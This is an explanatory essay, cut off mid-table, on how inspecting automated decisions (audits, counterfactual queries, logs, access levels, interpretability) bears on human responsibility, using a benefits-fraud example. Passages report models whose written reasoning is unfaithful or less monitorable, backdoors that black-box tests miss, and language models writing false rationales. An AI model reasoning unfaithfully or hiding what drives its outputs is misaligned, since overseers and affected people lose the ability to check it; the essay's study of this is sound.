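# Inspectability of automated decisions and human responsibility for them

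## What is an automated decision, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

An automated decision is a judgement about a particular case, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a benefits claim, that software either makes outright or supplies to a person who acts on it. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such software, and some of its outputs are wrong. A person harmed by a human official's mistake can ask for the reasons, dispute them and complain to a superior. Each of those steps gets harder when the reasons lie partly in a program, because the official may not know how the program reached its output, and sometimes nobody does. A decision is *inspectable* when someone can examine and test how it was reached. Whether inspectability is enough to make the people who rely on the software responsible for its errors is a separate question from whether they can be responsible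 without it, and both answers depend on what "responsible" means.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Some systems make decisions by themselves. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes how a lender could automate its lending with a program that gathers the applicant's details, pulls a credit report and issues a decision based on the credit score. Other systems advise a human, who makes the final decision. This is usually called decision support, and Zeiser (2024) held in *Owning Decisions* that most AI systems then in use worked this way. Zeiser divides decision-support tools into descriptive tools, which provide information about a case, and prescriptive tools, which recommend a course of action.

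European law treats deciding and advising differently. Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an office, the difference can be hard to see, because a human who approves every output still formally makes the decision.

Suppose a man claims a benefit from an agency that uses software to look for fraud. The software compares his claim with earlier ones and gives it a score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more suspicious. A caseworker sees the score and stops the payment, but the claim was honest. Four parties are involved. The *provider* is the company that developed the software, and the *deployer* is the agency that uses it (an agency that writes its own software is both). The *relying person* is the caseworker, who acts on the output. The *affected person*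 is the man whose payment was stopped.

On its own, a score of 0.82 is a description. If the agency has told its staff to stop every payment that scores above 0.80, it also works as an instruction, and somebody has already decided how many honest claimants the agency will cut off for each fraud it catches. Zeiser is mainly concerned with value judgements like this. His example is Susan, a recruiter who follows a ranking tool without knowing how it weighs work experience against education and other skills. Her choice of candidate is less her own than it would be if she had understood and endorsed the weighting. Zeiser calls this aspect of responsibility *attributability* and distinguishes it from blame. A caseworker who doesn't know about the trade-off behind the 0.80 threshold is in much the same position as Susan.

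### Three questions for the caseworker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists liability, blameworthiness, role and causation among the notions that overlap with moral responsibility. "Is the caseworker responsible?" is therefore a poor question as it stands, and it is better to ask her three other questions.

The claimant will probably begin by asking the caseworker, "Why did you stop my money?" He is entitled to ask because she stopped it. *Answerability* means being open to a legitimate demand of this kind, to explain and justify what one did, whether or not one was at fault. Usage varies. Zeiser defines answerability as the ability to explain and justify, so someone who relied on an opaque system falls short of it. On the more demanding reading, which Zeiser finds in the philosopher Smith, answerability depends on being open to the demand.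 That reading fits the benefits office better, because a caseworker who can say only "the score was high" still owes the man a reason, and her inability to give one is a problem because she owes it. She cannot pass this duty to the software. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, a 2026 proposal, starts from the same point and assigns the duty to answer for an output to institutional roles, since the system that produced the output cannot answer for it.

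It is harder to say whether she is *blameworthy*, which requires fault without an excuse. If the claimant's payslips were on her screen and she did not bother to open them, she looks blameworthy. If she read the whole file, found nothing that settled the matter, and had good grounds to trust the score, she may not be, even though her answer to the claimant rested on a false belief.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate someone or to bear a penalty, and it can apply without fault. Goetze recalls that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s to make software developers strictly liable for their products, as makers of hazardous materials can be, even where they have technically done nothing wrong. Organisations can also be liable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) reports that most Western countries accept the liability of corporate bodies in civil and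 administrative law, usually including public organisations. So the caseworker could owe an explanation and deserve no blame, while her employer pays. Zeiser points out another possible combination, in which someone who relies on a black-box system is unable to justify the resulting decision but deserves blame for negligently relying on it.

### What she knew and what she could do

On most classical accounts, a person deserves blame only if they meet at least two conditions, which *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) sets out. The *epistemic condition* is that the person knew certain facts about what they were doing, and the *control condition* is that they had enough influence over it. Ignorance or lack of control excuses a person only if they are not to blame for it. A driver who never had the brakes serviced, for example, is not excused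 by being unable to stop. Some philosophers add further conditions, such as intention or the quality of a person's will, but the dispute over automated decisions is mostly about knowledge and control.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a clear case of missing control. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, visibility is bad, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible, and that society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost. The caseworker seems to have much more control. She, not the score, stopped the payment, and she could have let it through or asked the man for documents. She has less control if the agency punishes staff who depart from the score or allows them only a minute for each file, but she still has some.

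The difficult part is deciding whether the caseworker, who did not know that the claim was honest, should have known. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his own classifies it as benign, with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have acted on his suspicion. It is hard to call him careless, since his evidence favoured deferring to the system, and Lang and colleagues conclude that he carries some of the responsibility for the misdiagnosis but not all of it. The caseworker may have the same excuse. How good it is depends partly on what she could have found out about the 0.82 before she acted on it.

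### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets the two conditions. One of his examples is an office lift that adjusts itself to traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation, so no one at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias accepts this reply, but allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

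Set out a little more fully than Lang and colleagues have it, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. When a machine learns its behaviour, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can adequately check what it has learned or predict what it will do in a given case, so they lack that knowledge and control.
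3. Therefore no human is responsible for what such a machine does in those cases.
4. Some of what it does causes harm for which someone ought to be responsible.
5. Therefore there is a *responsibility gap*: a harm that calls for a responsible human, where no human meets the conditions.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work, so the gap will not go away by itself.

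Inspectability is meant to defeat premise 2. Much of Matthias's case for that premise is a history of how well programmers could inspect their software. The author of a conventional program writes it line by line. She can explain how it works, an observer can check her explanation, and she is responsible for finding and fixing any errors. An expert system draws conclusions from facts and rules written in symbols, which people can read and correct. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical weights, and has no such rules to read. Matthias held that one can feed it test cases and watch the results, but cannot see what information it contains or, worse, what it lacks. In this history, programmers become less responsible as inspection becomes harder. If someone could examine and test how the software arrived at 0.82, some of the lost knowledge would return,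 and perhaps some of the responsibility too.

Opacity is not the only support for premise 2, though. Matthias also points to machines that keep learning while in use, so that an inspector's findings may soon be out of date, and to machines that work too fast for a human to steer, such as the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower. Neither problem arises when a fraud model stays fixed between updates and a caseworker has the claim in front of her, so inspectability is most likely to help in a case like hers.

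Matthias did consider putting a human in her position. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he calls it the "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the software was for places that had no expert, and because nobody would need the machines if each could have an expert. He dismisses it too quickly, since agencies and hospitals do put people beside their machines, to save time or to catch errors. The benefits agency has supplied the human Matthias thought unavailable, but it may not have given her a way to verify the machine's output.

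Premise 1 states a necessary condition for responsibility ("only if"). Showing that premise 2 is false of the caseworker therefore removes an obstacle to holding her responsible, but showing that she *is* responsible takes a further argument. Some philosophers deny that this obstacle, or any such responsibility gap, exists.

### Being called to account

Institutions hold hearings, commission audits and summon ministers even though philosophers have not settled what responsibility is. The standard description of these proceedings comes from Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, which range from a fine to a ruined reputation.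 Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but not that they follow. Without that possibility, the actor is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right.

In the benefits case, the claimant might take his complaint to a court, an ombudsman could investigate the agency, and parliament could question the minister. Each forum must decide whom to hold to account, and in a large organisation many people contribute to any result. Bovens writes that a forum can choose the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each official for his or her own contribution. He thinks the last is the most morally adequate. But courts and auditors often choose the organisation, because then they don't have to work out which official met which criteria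 for responsibility.

This is why an accountability procedure differs from moral responsibility. The minister who apologises to parliament for the stopped payment may never have heard of the software. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Fleisher, Cibralic, Basl and colleagues, 2025) defines accountability frameworks as systems of rules by which institutions encourage or sanction behaviour, while responsibility practices are the everyday practices of praise and blame. As Vierkant (2026) summarises their view in *Does Accountability Require Agency?*, a chief executive may have to answer questions, apologise and resign over harm that an AI system caused, without being to blame for it.

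Vierkant questions who may be held accountable under such rules. If only their good effects justify them, it is unclear why they could not also cover people who played no part in the harm. Some accepted practices already affect such people. When a company pays compensation, for example, its cleaners may lose a pay rise. The objection also matters in a benefits office, where an agency could make whoever stops a payment accountable for every honest claim that the software flags. The rule would be clear and might make staff more careful, but if a caseworker lost her job under it, that would not mean she had done anything wrong.

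Part of the confusion arises because writers use "accountability" in different senses. Zeiser, following the philosophers Watson and Shoemaker, uses it for blame and sanctions, and so treats knowledge and control as preconditions, whereas Bovens's definition includes neither. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, finds the same split elsewhere. On one prominent view, a person must be responsible in order to be accountable, but for Nissenbaum a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology has done.

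A caseworker who stops payments because she dislikes the claimants is blameworthy even if there is no procedure for holding her to account and no forum ever hears of it. A claimant may also demand an explanation that no rule yet obliges anyone to give. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, objects that Bovens describes established practices but says little about how they arise. She argues that public demands like this can help create the obligation.

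Lechterman holds that accountability can verify compliance with norms once people have settled them, but cannot supply the norms. If the agency's rule was to stop every payment that scored above 0.80, even a well-run hearing may find that the caseworker followed the rule and end without anyone asking whether she should have trusted the score.

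## What makes an automated decision inspectable?

Whether the caseworker could have checked the 0.82 depends on what she could do with the software besides read its scores. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, define an *inspectability mechanism* as any mechanism that lets a third party explore the behaviour and properties of a decision system. Their definition also covers the system's parts: the training data, the test data, the learning method and the cases that come in during use. Most importantly, they add that the mechanism must allow the forum to "ask questions" about the system and to "judge" it.

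Asking and judging both come from Bovens's description of accountability. Hauer and colleagues wanted a version that works without a hearing, because developers update their software too often for everyone to meet each time. Suppose the provider of the fraud software says it gets 95% of claims right. An auditor sends the software several hundred claims whose correct answers she already has, and counts the mistakes. She has asked a question and judged the answer without anyone from the company attending. What Hauer and colleagues call a *transparency mechanism* discloses information about a system's development or use. A forum can verify some of that information only by testing the system.

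Under this condition, a 300-page manual for the fraud model is not an inspectability mechanism, however accurate it is, because a reader can't submit a new case to it. A web page where anyone can enter an invented claim and get a score is one, even if the page doesn't explain how the model works. Hauer and colleagues have outside bodies in mind, but the condition also applies to the caseworker, who can only accept or reject the score if she can't query the software.

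### Who inspects what, and by what operation

Whether something is inspectable depends on who inspects it, what exactly they inspect, and how, much as whether something is visible depends on who is looking and from where. For example, the provider's engineers may be able to inspect the fraud model by running it on old claims, while the caseworker cannot inspect the score of 0.82 by changing one entry and asking for a new score. Two people who disagree about whether the agency's system is inspectable may just have different inspectors, objects, or methods in mind.

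Whether a decision is inspectable depends on who is inspecting it, because people differ in what they are allowed to see. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 93 services, most of which preserve or simulate dead people and pets. They looked only at what someone could check without opening an account or uploading anything. For 77 of the services, they found little information on deleting or exporting the material. Some of those companies may have a good deletion process that their public pages don't mention. In that case, their staff can inspect the process, but a man who objects to a chatbot of his dead sister cannot.

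Not everyone needs the same access to a system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest that the public could get its error rates while only regulators get its code. Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would steal the design or applicants would learn to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg would let others rebut such claims, since the organisation has its own reasons for making them. They also think technical opacity is a weaker excuse for secrecy than people suppose, because an organisation can disclose a lot even about a model that nobody understands.

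Inspection can also extend beyond the model. Hauer and colleagues note that harm can come from a wrong output, from the way people use the output, or from both. They describe access to the data, to the system's output for any input the inspector chooses, and to the system in real use, where an inspector might survey people affected by its decisions or send in test candidates. They rate the cost of opening the data as medium and the cost of the other two as high, mainly because someone who can query a model freely might rebuild it or learn how to trick it.

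Hauer and colleagues know of no inspectability mechanism for the earliest phase of development, when people decide what the system is for and how good it has to be. An outsider can read the requirements if the agency publishes them, but there is nothing to run. The agency's rule of stopping every payment above 0.80 belongs partly to this phase. A test can show how many honest claimants the rule catches, but not whether that number is acceptable.

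### Why source code is neither enough nor necessary

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls reading source code a very limited way of predicting what a program will do, though people who distrust a program often demand to see its code. This limit applies even to ordinary software. For software that learns, Hauer and colleagues point out that "the source code" could mean either the training program, which produces a statistical model from past cases, or the scoring program, which contains the finished model and uses it to score new cases.

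The training program for the fraud software might be 200 lines long, most of them calls to a free software package. The same lines would produce a model of late loan repayments if someone ran them on loan records. They contain nothing about what makes a benefit claim suspicious, because the model learns that from the data. The developers' settings and the measure of quality they used to choose between versions usually aren't in the code either. With some learning methods, the resulting model also depends on the order of the training cases and the rule for when to stop training.

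An inspector who also has the training data will still be guessing about the particular model that produced the 0.82. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same data can give rise to many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. The data can nonetheless give the inspector useful hints, for instance that one group of claimants hardly appears in it.

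The training code and its settings reveal what the developers chose. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 one of the objectives used to rank posts gave a "reaction", such as the angry face, five times as much weight as a "like". The change amplified emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weight in 2017 could not have predicted all of these effects, but she could have asked for a justification of it.

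An inspector can also learn something from a model's skeleton, its structure without the numbers it learned. When the social media platform X released the skeleton of its recommendation system, readers could see that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. In the benefits agency, a skeleton would show that the system applies a threshold to each claim's score, but not which claims end up above it.

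The scoring program is different because it contains the model. If the model is a scorecard of ten questions with points for each answer, a patient reader can learn everything from it. If it is a neural network, the reader sees a very long list of numbers. She can run the program to see how it scores various claims, but this kind of testing only requires a way to submit claims and receive scores, so she doesn't need the code. This is why Hauer and colleagues hold that in most cases an inspector doesn't need to look at either program.

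They are right as long as the claimant's lawyer is asking how the system behaves. Outputs don't reveal why the developers built it that way, and Cen and Alur note that intent matters to culpability in much of US law. If she wants to know whether somebody at the agency knew about a fault and left it in, she will need documents and witnesses.

### A test on a thousand old claims

The most basic test uses old cases with known outcomes. Suppose the agency has 1,000 past claims that it investigated thoroughly, and 50 of them were fraudulent. An auditor runs the model on all 1,000. The model flags 140, of which 40 were fraudulent and 100 honest.

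The model found 40 of the 50 frauds, or 80%. It was right about 890 of the 1,000 claims, but a model that never flagged anybody would have been right about 950. Of the 140 people it flagged, 71% had done nothing wrong. A caseworker who knew this would treat a flag as a reason to open the file, not as a finding of fraud.

Now the auditor sorts the honest claims into two groups of claimants, A and B.

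| Honest claims | Number | Wrongly flagged | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Group B | 750 | 40 | 5.3% |
| Both groups | 950 | 100 | 10.5% |

An honest person in group A is more than five times as likely to come under suspicion as an honest person in group B, but no single file shows this. One of the 60 files might contain irregular earnings and two changes of address, and a careful caseworker may well find its high score understandable. She may think the same about the next file, and about a wrongly flagged file from group B. The fault is a difference between two rates, which can only be measured across many cases. Even with access to every number in the model, she could not learn from one man's claim how often honest people like him are flagged.

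Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which measures how likely chance is to produce a gap this wide. The auditor starts from a presumption, in this case that the model wrongly flags both groups at the same rate, and decides how strong the evidence must be to reject it. They compare this to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the presumption were true, about 21 of the 100 wrong flags would fall on group A, but 60 did. Chance would produce a gap that wide far less than once in a million tries.

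Besides accounting for chance, which is the easy part, the auditor has to trust the labels, because the agency itself decided which claims were "fraudulent" and which were "honest". If its investigators looked harder at group A in the past, they will have missed more of the fraud in group B, and some of that group's 750 "honest" claims will actually be fraudulent. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group. Cen and Alur describe how this information can be missing under a New York City law on hiring software. Its rules bar auditors from inferring a person's race or sex, so the analysis leaves out applicants who did not state theirs.

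The test also does not reveal what causes the disparity. The model may be using a stand-in for group membership, such as postcode, or people in group A may more often have irregular earnings, which are associated with fraud in the agency's records. Cofone and Strandburg call the pattern of a system's errors its *error profile*. They propose that when accuracy differs between social groups, the decision-maker should have to disclose more, unless it can rebut the presumption that something is wrong. That seems a sensible use of a test that finds a disparity without explaining it.

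### Queries about people who do not exist

An inspector who can make up her own inputs can look for the cause of a decision. For a simple test, Hauer and colleagues suggest submitting the same case twice, once as a 23-year-old and once as a 65-year-old, and comparing the results. In the benefits office, the auditor would copy the man's claim, change only the postcode and run it again. If the score falls from 0.82 to 0.61, she has learned that his postcode affected his score, which she could not have learned from his file or the thousand old claims.

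Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) turn the idea into a formal condition. Let P be the program, *i* a reference case and *i′* any other case. One function, d_In, measures how far apart two cases are, and another, d_Out, measures how far apart two outputs are. The program is *func-clean* if, for every such pair of cases,

d_Out(P(*i*), P(*i′*)) ≤ f(d_In(*i*, *i′*)),

where f sets how much the outputs may differ, given how much the cases differ. Roughly, similar cases must get similar scores. Suppose the agency agrees that postcodes are irrelevant, so that two claims which differ only in postcode are at distance 0, and suppose it sets f(0) = 0.05. The man's two scores differ by 0.21, which is more than 0.05, so the program fails.

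The condition is weaker than it looks. It doesn't settle whether 0.82 or 0.61 is the better score for the man, and a program that gave every claimant 0.82 would meet it. Somebody also has to decide which differences between people count, a moral and legal question that must be answered before the formula can be applied. Biewer and colleagues put these choices into a "contract" between the software's manufacturer and its user, so they are at least written down and people can dispute them.

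Unlike most audits, the method can help the person handling individual cases. Biewer and colleagues imagine a university employee, Unica, who oversees software that scores applicants to a PhD programme on their last institution's rank, their grades and a test result. Unica is supposed to reject everyone below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. Without help, she would have to check every case by hand for signs of unfairness, which is tedious and error-prone. Their monitor searches for inputs that are likely to break the condition and alerts her to scores that seem unfair. A caseworker with a similar tool could check the 0.82 score for signs of unfairness before she stopped the payment.

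Cen and Alur list several advantages of testing from outside. The auditor can try situations that have not come up yet and reuse the test after the developers rebuild the model, and the company can keep its secrets. Cen and Alur also compare this with auditing a human hiring department, where an auditor could give the staff invented applications, but the staff could behave better than usual while she watched. With software, they write, the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

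The diesel emissions scandal suggests that "guaranteed" is too strong. European regulators checked new cars with a single, exactly specified test. Biewer and colleagues recount that carmakers could then easily write software that detected the test and switched off the emission cleaning everywhere else. Millions of cars carried such software over more than ten years. The cars ran cleaner during the test, much as the hiring staff might behave better while an auditor watched. Biewer and colleagues propose that inspectors try driving patterns close but not identical to the official one, which are harder to prepare for.

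The number of possible inputs also limits what a tester can learn, more for some systems than for others. If the fraud model used 20 yes-or-no entries, there would be about a million possible claims, and a computer could run them all. A language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of possible inputs 100 fragments long has 470 digits. A tester can try only a tiny sample of these, and her findings depend on how well she chooses it.

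### Logs of single decisions

The claimant cares about one decision. To examine it months later, an inspector needs a record of what the software received, which version of the model ran, what score it produced and what the caseworker did next. She can then run the same version on the same input and check whether it gives 0.82 again. She may also find faults that no test of the model would catch, such as a clerk entering the man's income twice or the caseworker closing his file after eight seconds. One record isn't enough to calculate error rates, but a thousand records with known outcomes can be used for the test on old claims.

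A decision can be rerun only if someone has kept the version of the system that made it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders cannot independently replicate a test of the most advanced AI models unless they keep access to the same model after the company has updated it. For a system that keeps learning while in use, one of Matthias's worries, the agency would have to save a copy at every step.

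The main weakness of a log is that the party under inspection produces it. Kroll and colleagues argue that an audit log can't guarantee that the program described on paper is the one that ran unless outsiders also have the code, the inputs and the full operating environment. A taxpayer facing an audit, for example, can read the published rule for selecting people and still wonder whether the rule or an official selected him. They propose designing software from the start so that outsiders can verify that it treated every case by the same procedure, even when parts of the procedure have to stay secret, and they show how the US diversity visa lottery could be rebuilt this way. Few agencies consider this kind of verification when they buy software, and it is hard to add afterwards.

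The people around the system leave records as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors of leading AI companies access to incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. In the benefits case, the minutes of the meeting that chose 0.80 could matter more than anything in the model. (An AI agent leaves a log of a whole sequence of actions, its trajectory, which brings difficulties of its own.)

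### Levels of access

Auditors of AI systems classify access by colour, using terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the usual definitions. With *black-box* access, an inspector can send inputs and study outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the inner workings. If the fraud software showed caseworkers only "flag" or "no flag", an auditor who could see the 0.82 behind the flag would have a small degree of grey-box access. *White-box* access is complete. The inspector can see the weights, follow the numbers the network computes for a given input, and train the model further to find out what it can do. *Outside-the-box* access covers materials such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

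Cen and Alur compare auditing a model to inspecting a car. Black-box access lets the auditor crash-test the car, and access to the model's weights also lets her inspect every component. They argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it yields evidence about the particular system in use. Their position is closer to that of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* than the title suggests, because they concede that black-box access is not always sufficient. How much more access an inspector needs depends largely on the system. Queries will tell her most of what she needs to know about a fraud model with 20 entries, but not about a language model. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

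Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, suits a model that is much more capable than the last one. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, since an evaluator who can see enough of a model may be able to reconstruct parts of it. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators run their analyses there.

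In practice, outside evaluators often get black-box access, limited information that they cannot verify, and very little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days in most cases, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. In another case, OpenAI assured the evaluation organisation METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was useful, but it does not meet Hauer and colleagues' definition of inspection because METR had no way to question it.

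### Reading the inside of a neural network

It is now possible to see some of the information a neural network contains, which Matthias wrote in 2004 could not be done. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out, from a network's internal numbers, the computation that turns its input into its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, finds the strongest evidence in small, well-defined tasks.

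One of these tasks is to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the keys to". The right answer is "Anna", and researchers have traced how a language model arrives at it. Some components detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress that name, and a third group copies the remaining name into the output. Another well-understood mechanism, the *induction head*, continues patterns. When a word reappears in a text, the induction head makes the word that followed it earlier more likely to come next. In these cases researchers can identify the parts that cause the behaviour, rather than only describe a correlation.

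Research is still far from explaining a model's decision about a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the main difficulties. Explanations are often incomplete, so a researcher who has found one mechanism may not know whether others also contribute to the behaviour. Large models and complex behaviour take far more time and resources to study, because the relevant computation is spread over many components and, in long outputs, over many steps. A researcher who has correctly identified a mechanism may still be unable to control the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for one that she switches off. The paper treats these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers. That may turn out to be correct, but caseworkers have to decide claims before these problems are solved.

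Internal access is already useful for more modest purposes. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators who can manipulate a model's internal states have found dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs missed. Evaluators can also look for internal patterns associated with honesty or lying. Most of this work is on large language models. If the agency's fraud model is a small statistical one, its auditor will learn more, with less effort, from the thousand claims than from the model's internals.

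### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models of 2025 and 2026 write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, before they answer. If an agency used such a model to assess claims, the caseworker could read the model's stated reasons for recommending that a payment be stopped. This form of inspection is convenient because it requires no statistics or access to the model's weights, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

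Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes several tests for this. One research team cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or rephrased it. If the model gives the same answer despite an error inserted into a crucial step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Other researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint reports this in its reasoning.

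In one experiment, three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than models that do not reason at length. But the experiment used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Other work in the same review suggests that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on the structure of the reasoning. So a developer cannot certify a model's reasoning about benefit claims by testing it once on exam questions.

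Even faithful reasoning may not help much if it leaves things out. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, roughly how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. If the man's postcode changed the decision, a chain of thought that discussed only his payslips would mislead a caseworker, even if every sentence were true. *Lie to Me* reports that monitorability differs sharply between model families.

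A new model can also be harder to monitor than an earlier one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported in the same month that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's design, a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until models reasoned in a form that no human could read. They did not necessarily think that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

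Outsiders have trouble following these changes because developers measure them differently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in separate research but does not report on it systematically in the documents it publishes under its safety framework. Outside researchers can test models themselves, and one group has compared 18 frontier models.

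A caseworker does not have to wait for such comparisons if her software allows queries. Suppose the written reasoning gives the man's two changes of address as the ground for suspicion. She can remove both from a copy of the claim and run it again. If the recommendation stays the same, she has good reason to doubt that they were the ground, however sensible the written reasoning sounds.

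## How does inspectability differ from transparency and from explanation?

Inspection is different from explanation and can be used to check it, as when a caseworker deletes two changes of address from a copy of a claim and runs the copy again. People often use both words, and "transparency", for anything that makes software easier to understand. As a result, an agency that has published a description of its software may believe it has made the software inspectable, and a claimant who has received reasons may believe that someone has checked them.

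*Transparency* means disclosing information about a system, and an *explanation* is meant to help someone understand why the system gave a particular output. Somebody else usually decides what the reader learns from either one, whereas an inspector chooses her own question and gets the answer from the system or its records.

### Where the three come apart

Many developers publish a *model card*, a short document that describes what a model is for, what data it learned from and how it performed in tests. Suppose the card for the fraud software reports, correctly, that the model wrongly flags 10.5% of honest claims. A claimant's lawyer who doubts this figure can't use the card to check it. She also can't find out from the card that the rate is 30% for group A, unless the provider included it. The provider has been transparent, up to a point, but the lawyer still can't inspect the software.

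She could check both rates if the provider also published the thousand test claims with their scores and true outcomes. So disclosure sometimes makes inspection possible, particularly when it includes the evidence and not just a summary. Inspection also depends on whether the reader can understand what is disclosed. Pamuk objects in *Beyond Transparency* that technical disclosures mostly empower experts at private AI companies, because citizens and officials find them hard to understand.

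Now suppose the agency publishes nothing about its model, which is a neural network, but lets anyone submit invented claims and see the scores. Testers could discover that some postcodes raise the score. But they and the people who built the model might still be unable to explain why the man's claim scored 0.82 and not 0.74. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes systems whose inputs interact in so many ways that nobody can trace an output back to particular factors, even though a computer can calculate every step. People can inspect such a system without being able to explain its individual outputs. Inspection can still provide part of an explanation. A tester who finds that another postcode would have lowered the score to 0.61 knows that the postcode mattered, but not how the model combined it with everything else.

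An agency can also supply an explanation that nobody has inspected. It might have a language model write the man a clear, polite letter attributing the decision to a mismatch between his declared earnings and his employer's records. If his postcode affected the score and the mismatch didn't, the letter gives the wrong reason. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls such explanations "hallucinated rationales" and warns that they may refer to evidence that is not in the record. The man may be worse off than if he had received no explanation, because he will spend his appeal proving that his earnings were in order.

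### How software explains an output afterwards

An explanation is *post hoc* if a person or program constructs it after the system has produced its output. One prominent program that does this is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. As Peters describes it, LIME alters the entries in a case, records how the outputs change, and fits a much simpler model to the results. It then lists the factors with the most weight in the simple model. For a system that distinguishes flu from food poisoning, LIME might explain a diagnosis of flu by listing sneezing, headache and no fatigue.

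Call the fraud model f and the simple model g. For each altered claim z, the simple model's error is f(z) − g(z). LIME looks for a g with few factors that keeps the total of

π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the altered claims small. The weight π(z) is larger for claims that closely resemble the real one, which is why the method is called "local". The simple model only has to imitate the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case.

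Suppose a fraud model scores claimants 0.82 if they have recently moved and also have irregular earnings, and 0.22 otherwise. The simple model can't reproduce these scores because it can only add up a separate contribution from each factor. If the four possible combinations of factors count equally, its best fit starts at 0.07 and adds 0.30 for a recent move and 0.30 for irregular earnings.

| Claim | Fraud model's score | Simple model's estimate |
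|---|---|---|
| Recent move, irregular earnings | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Recent move, regular earnings | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| No move, irregular earnings | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| No move, regular earnings | 0.22 | 0.07 |

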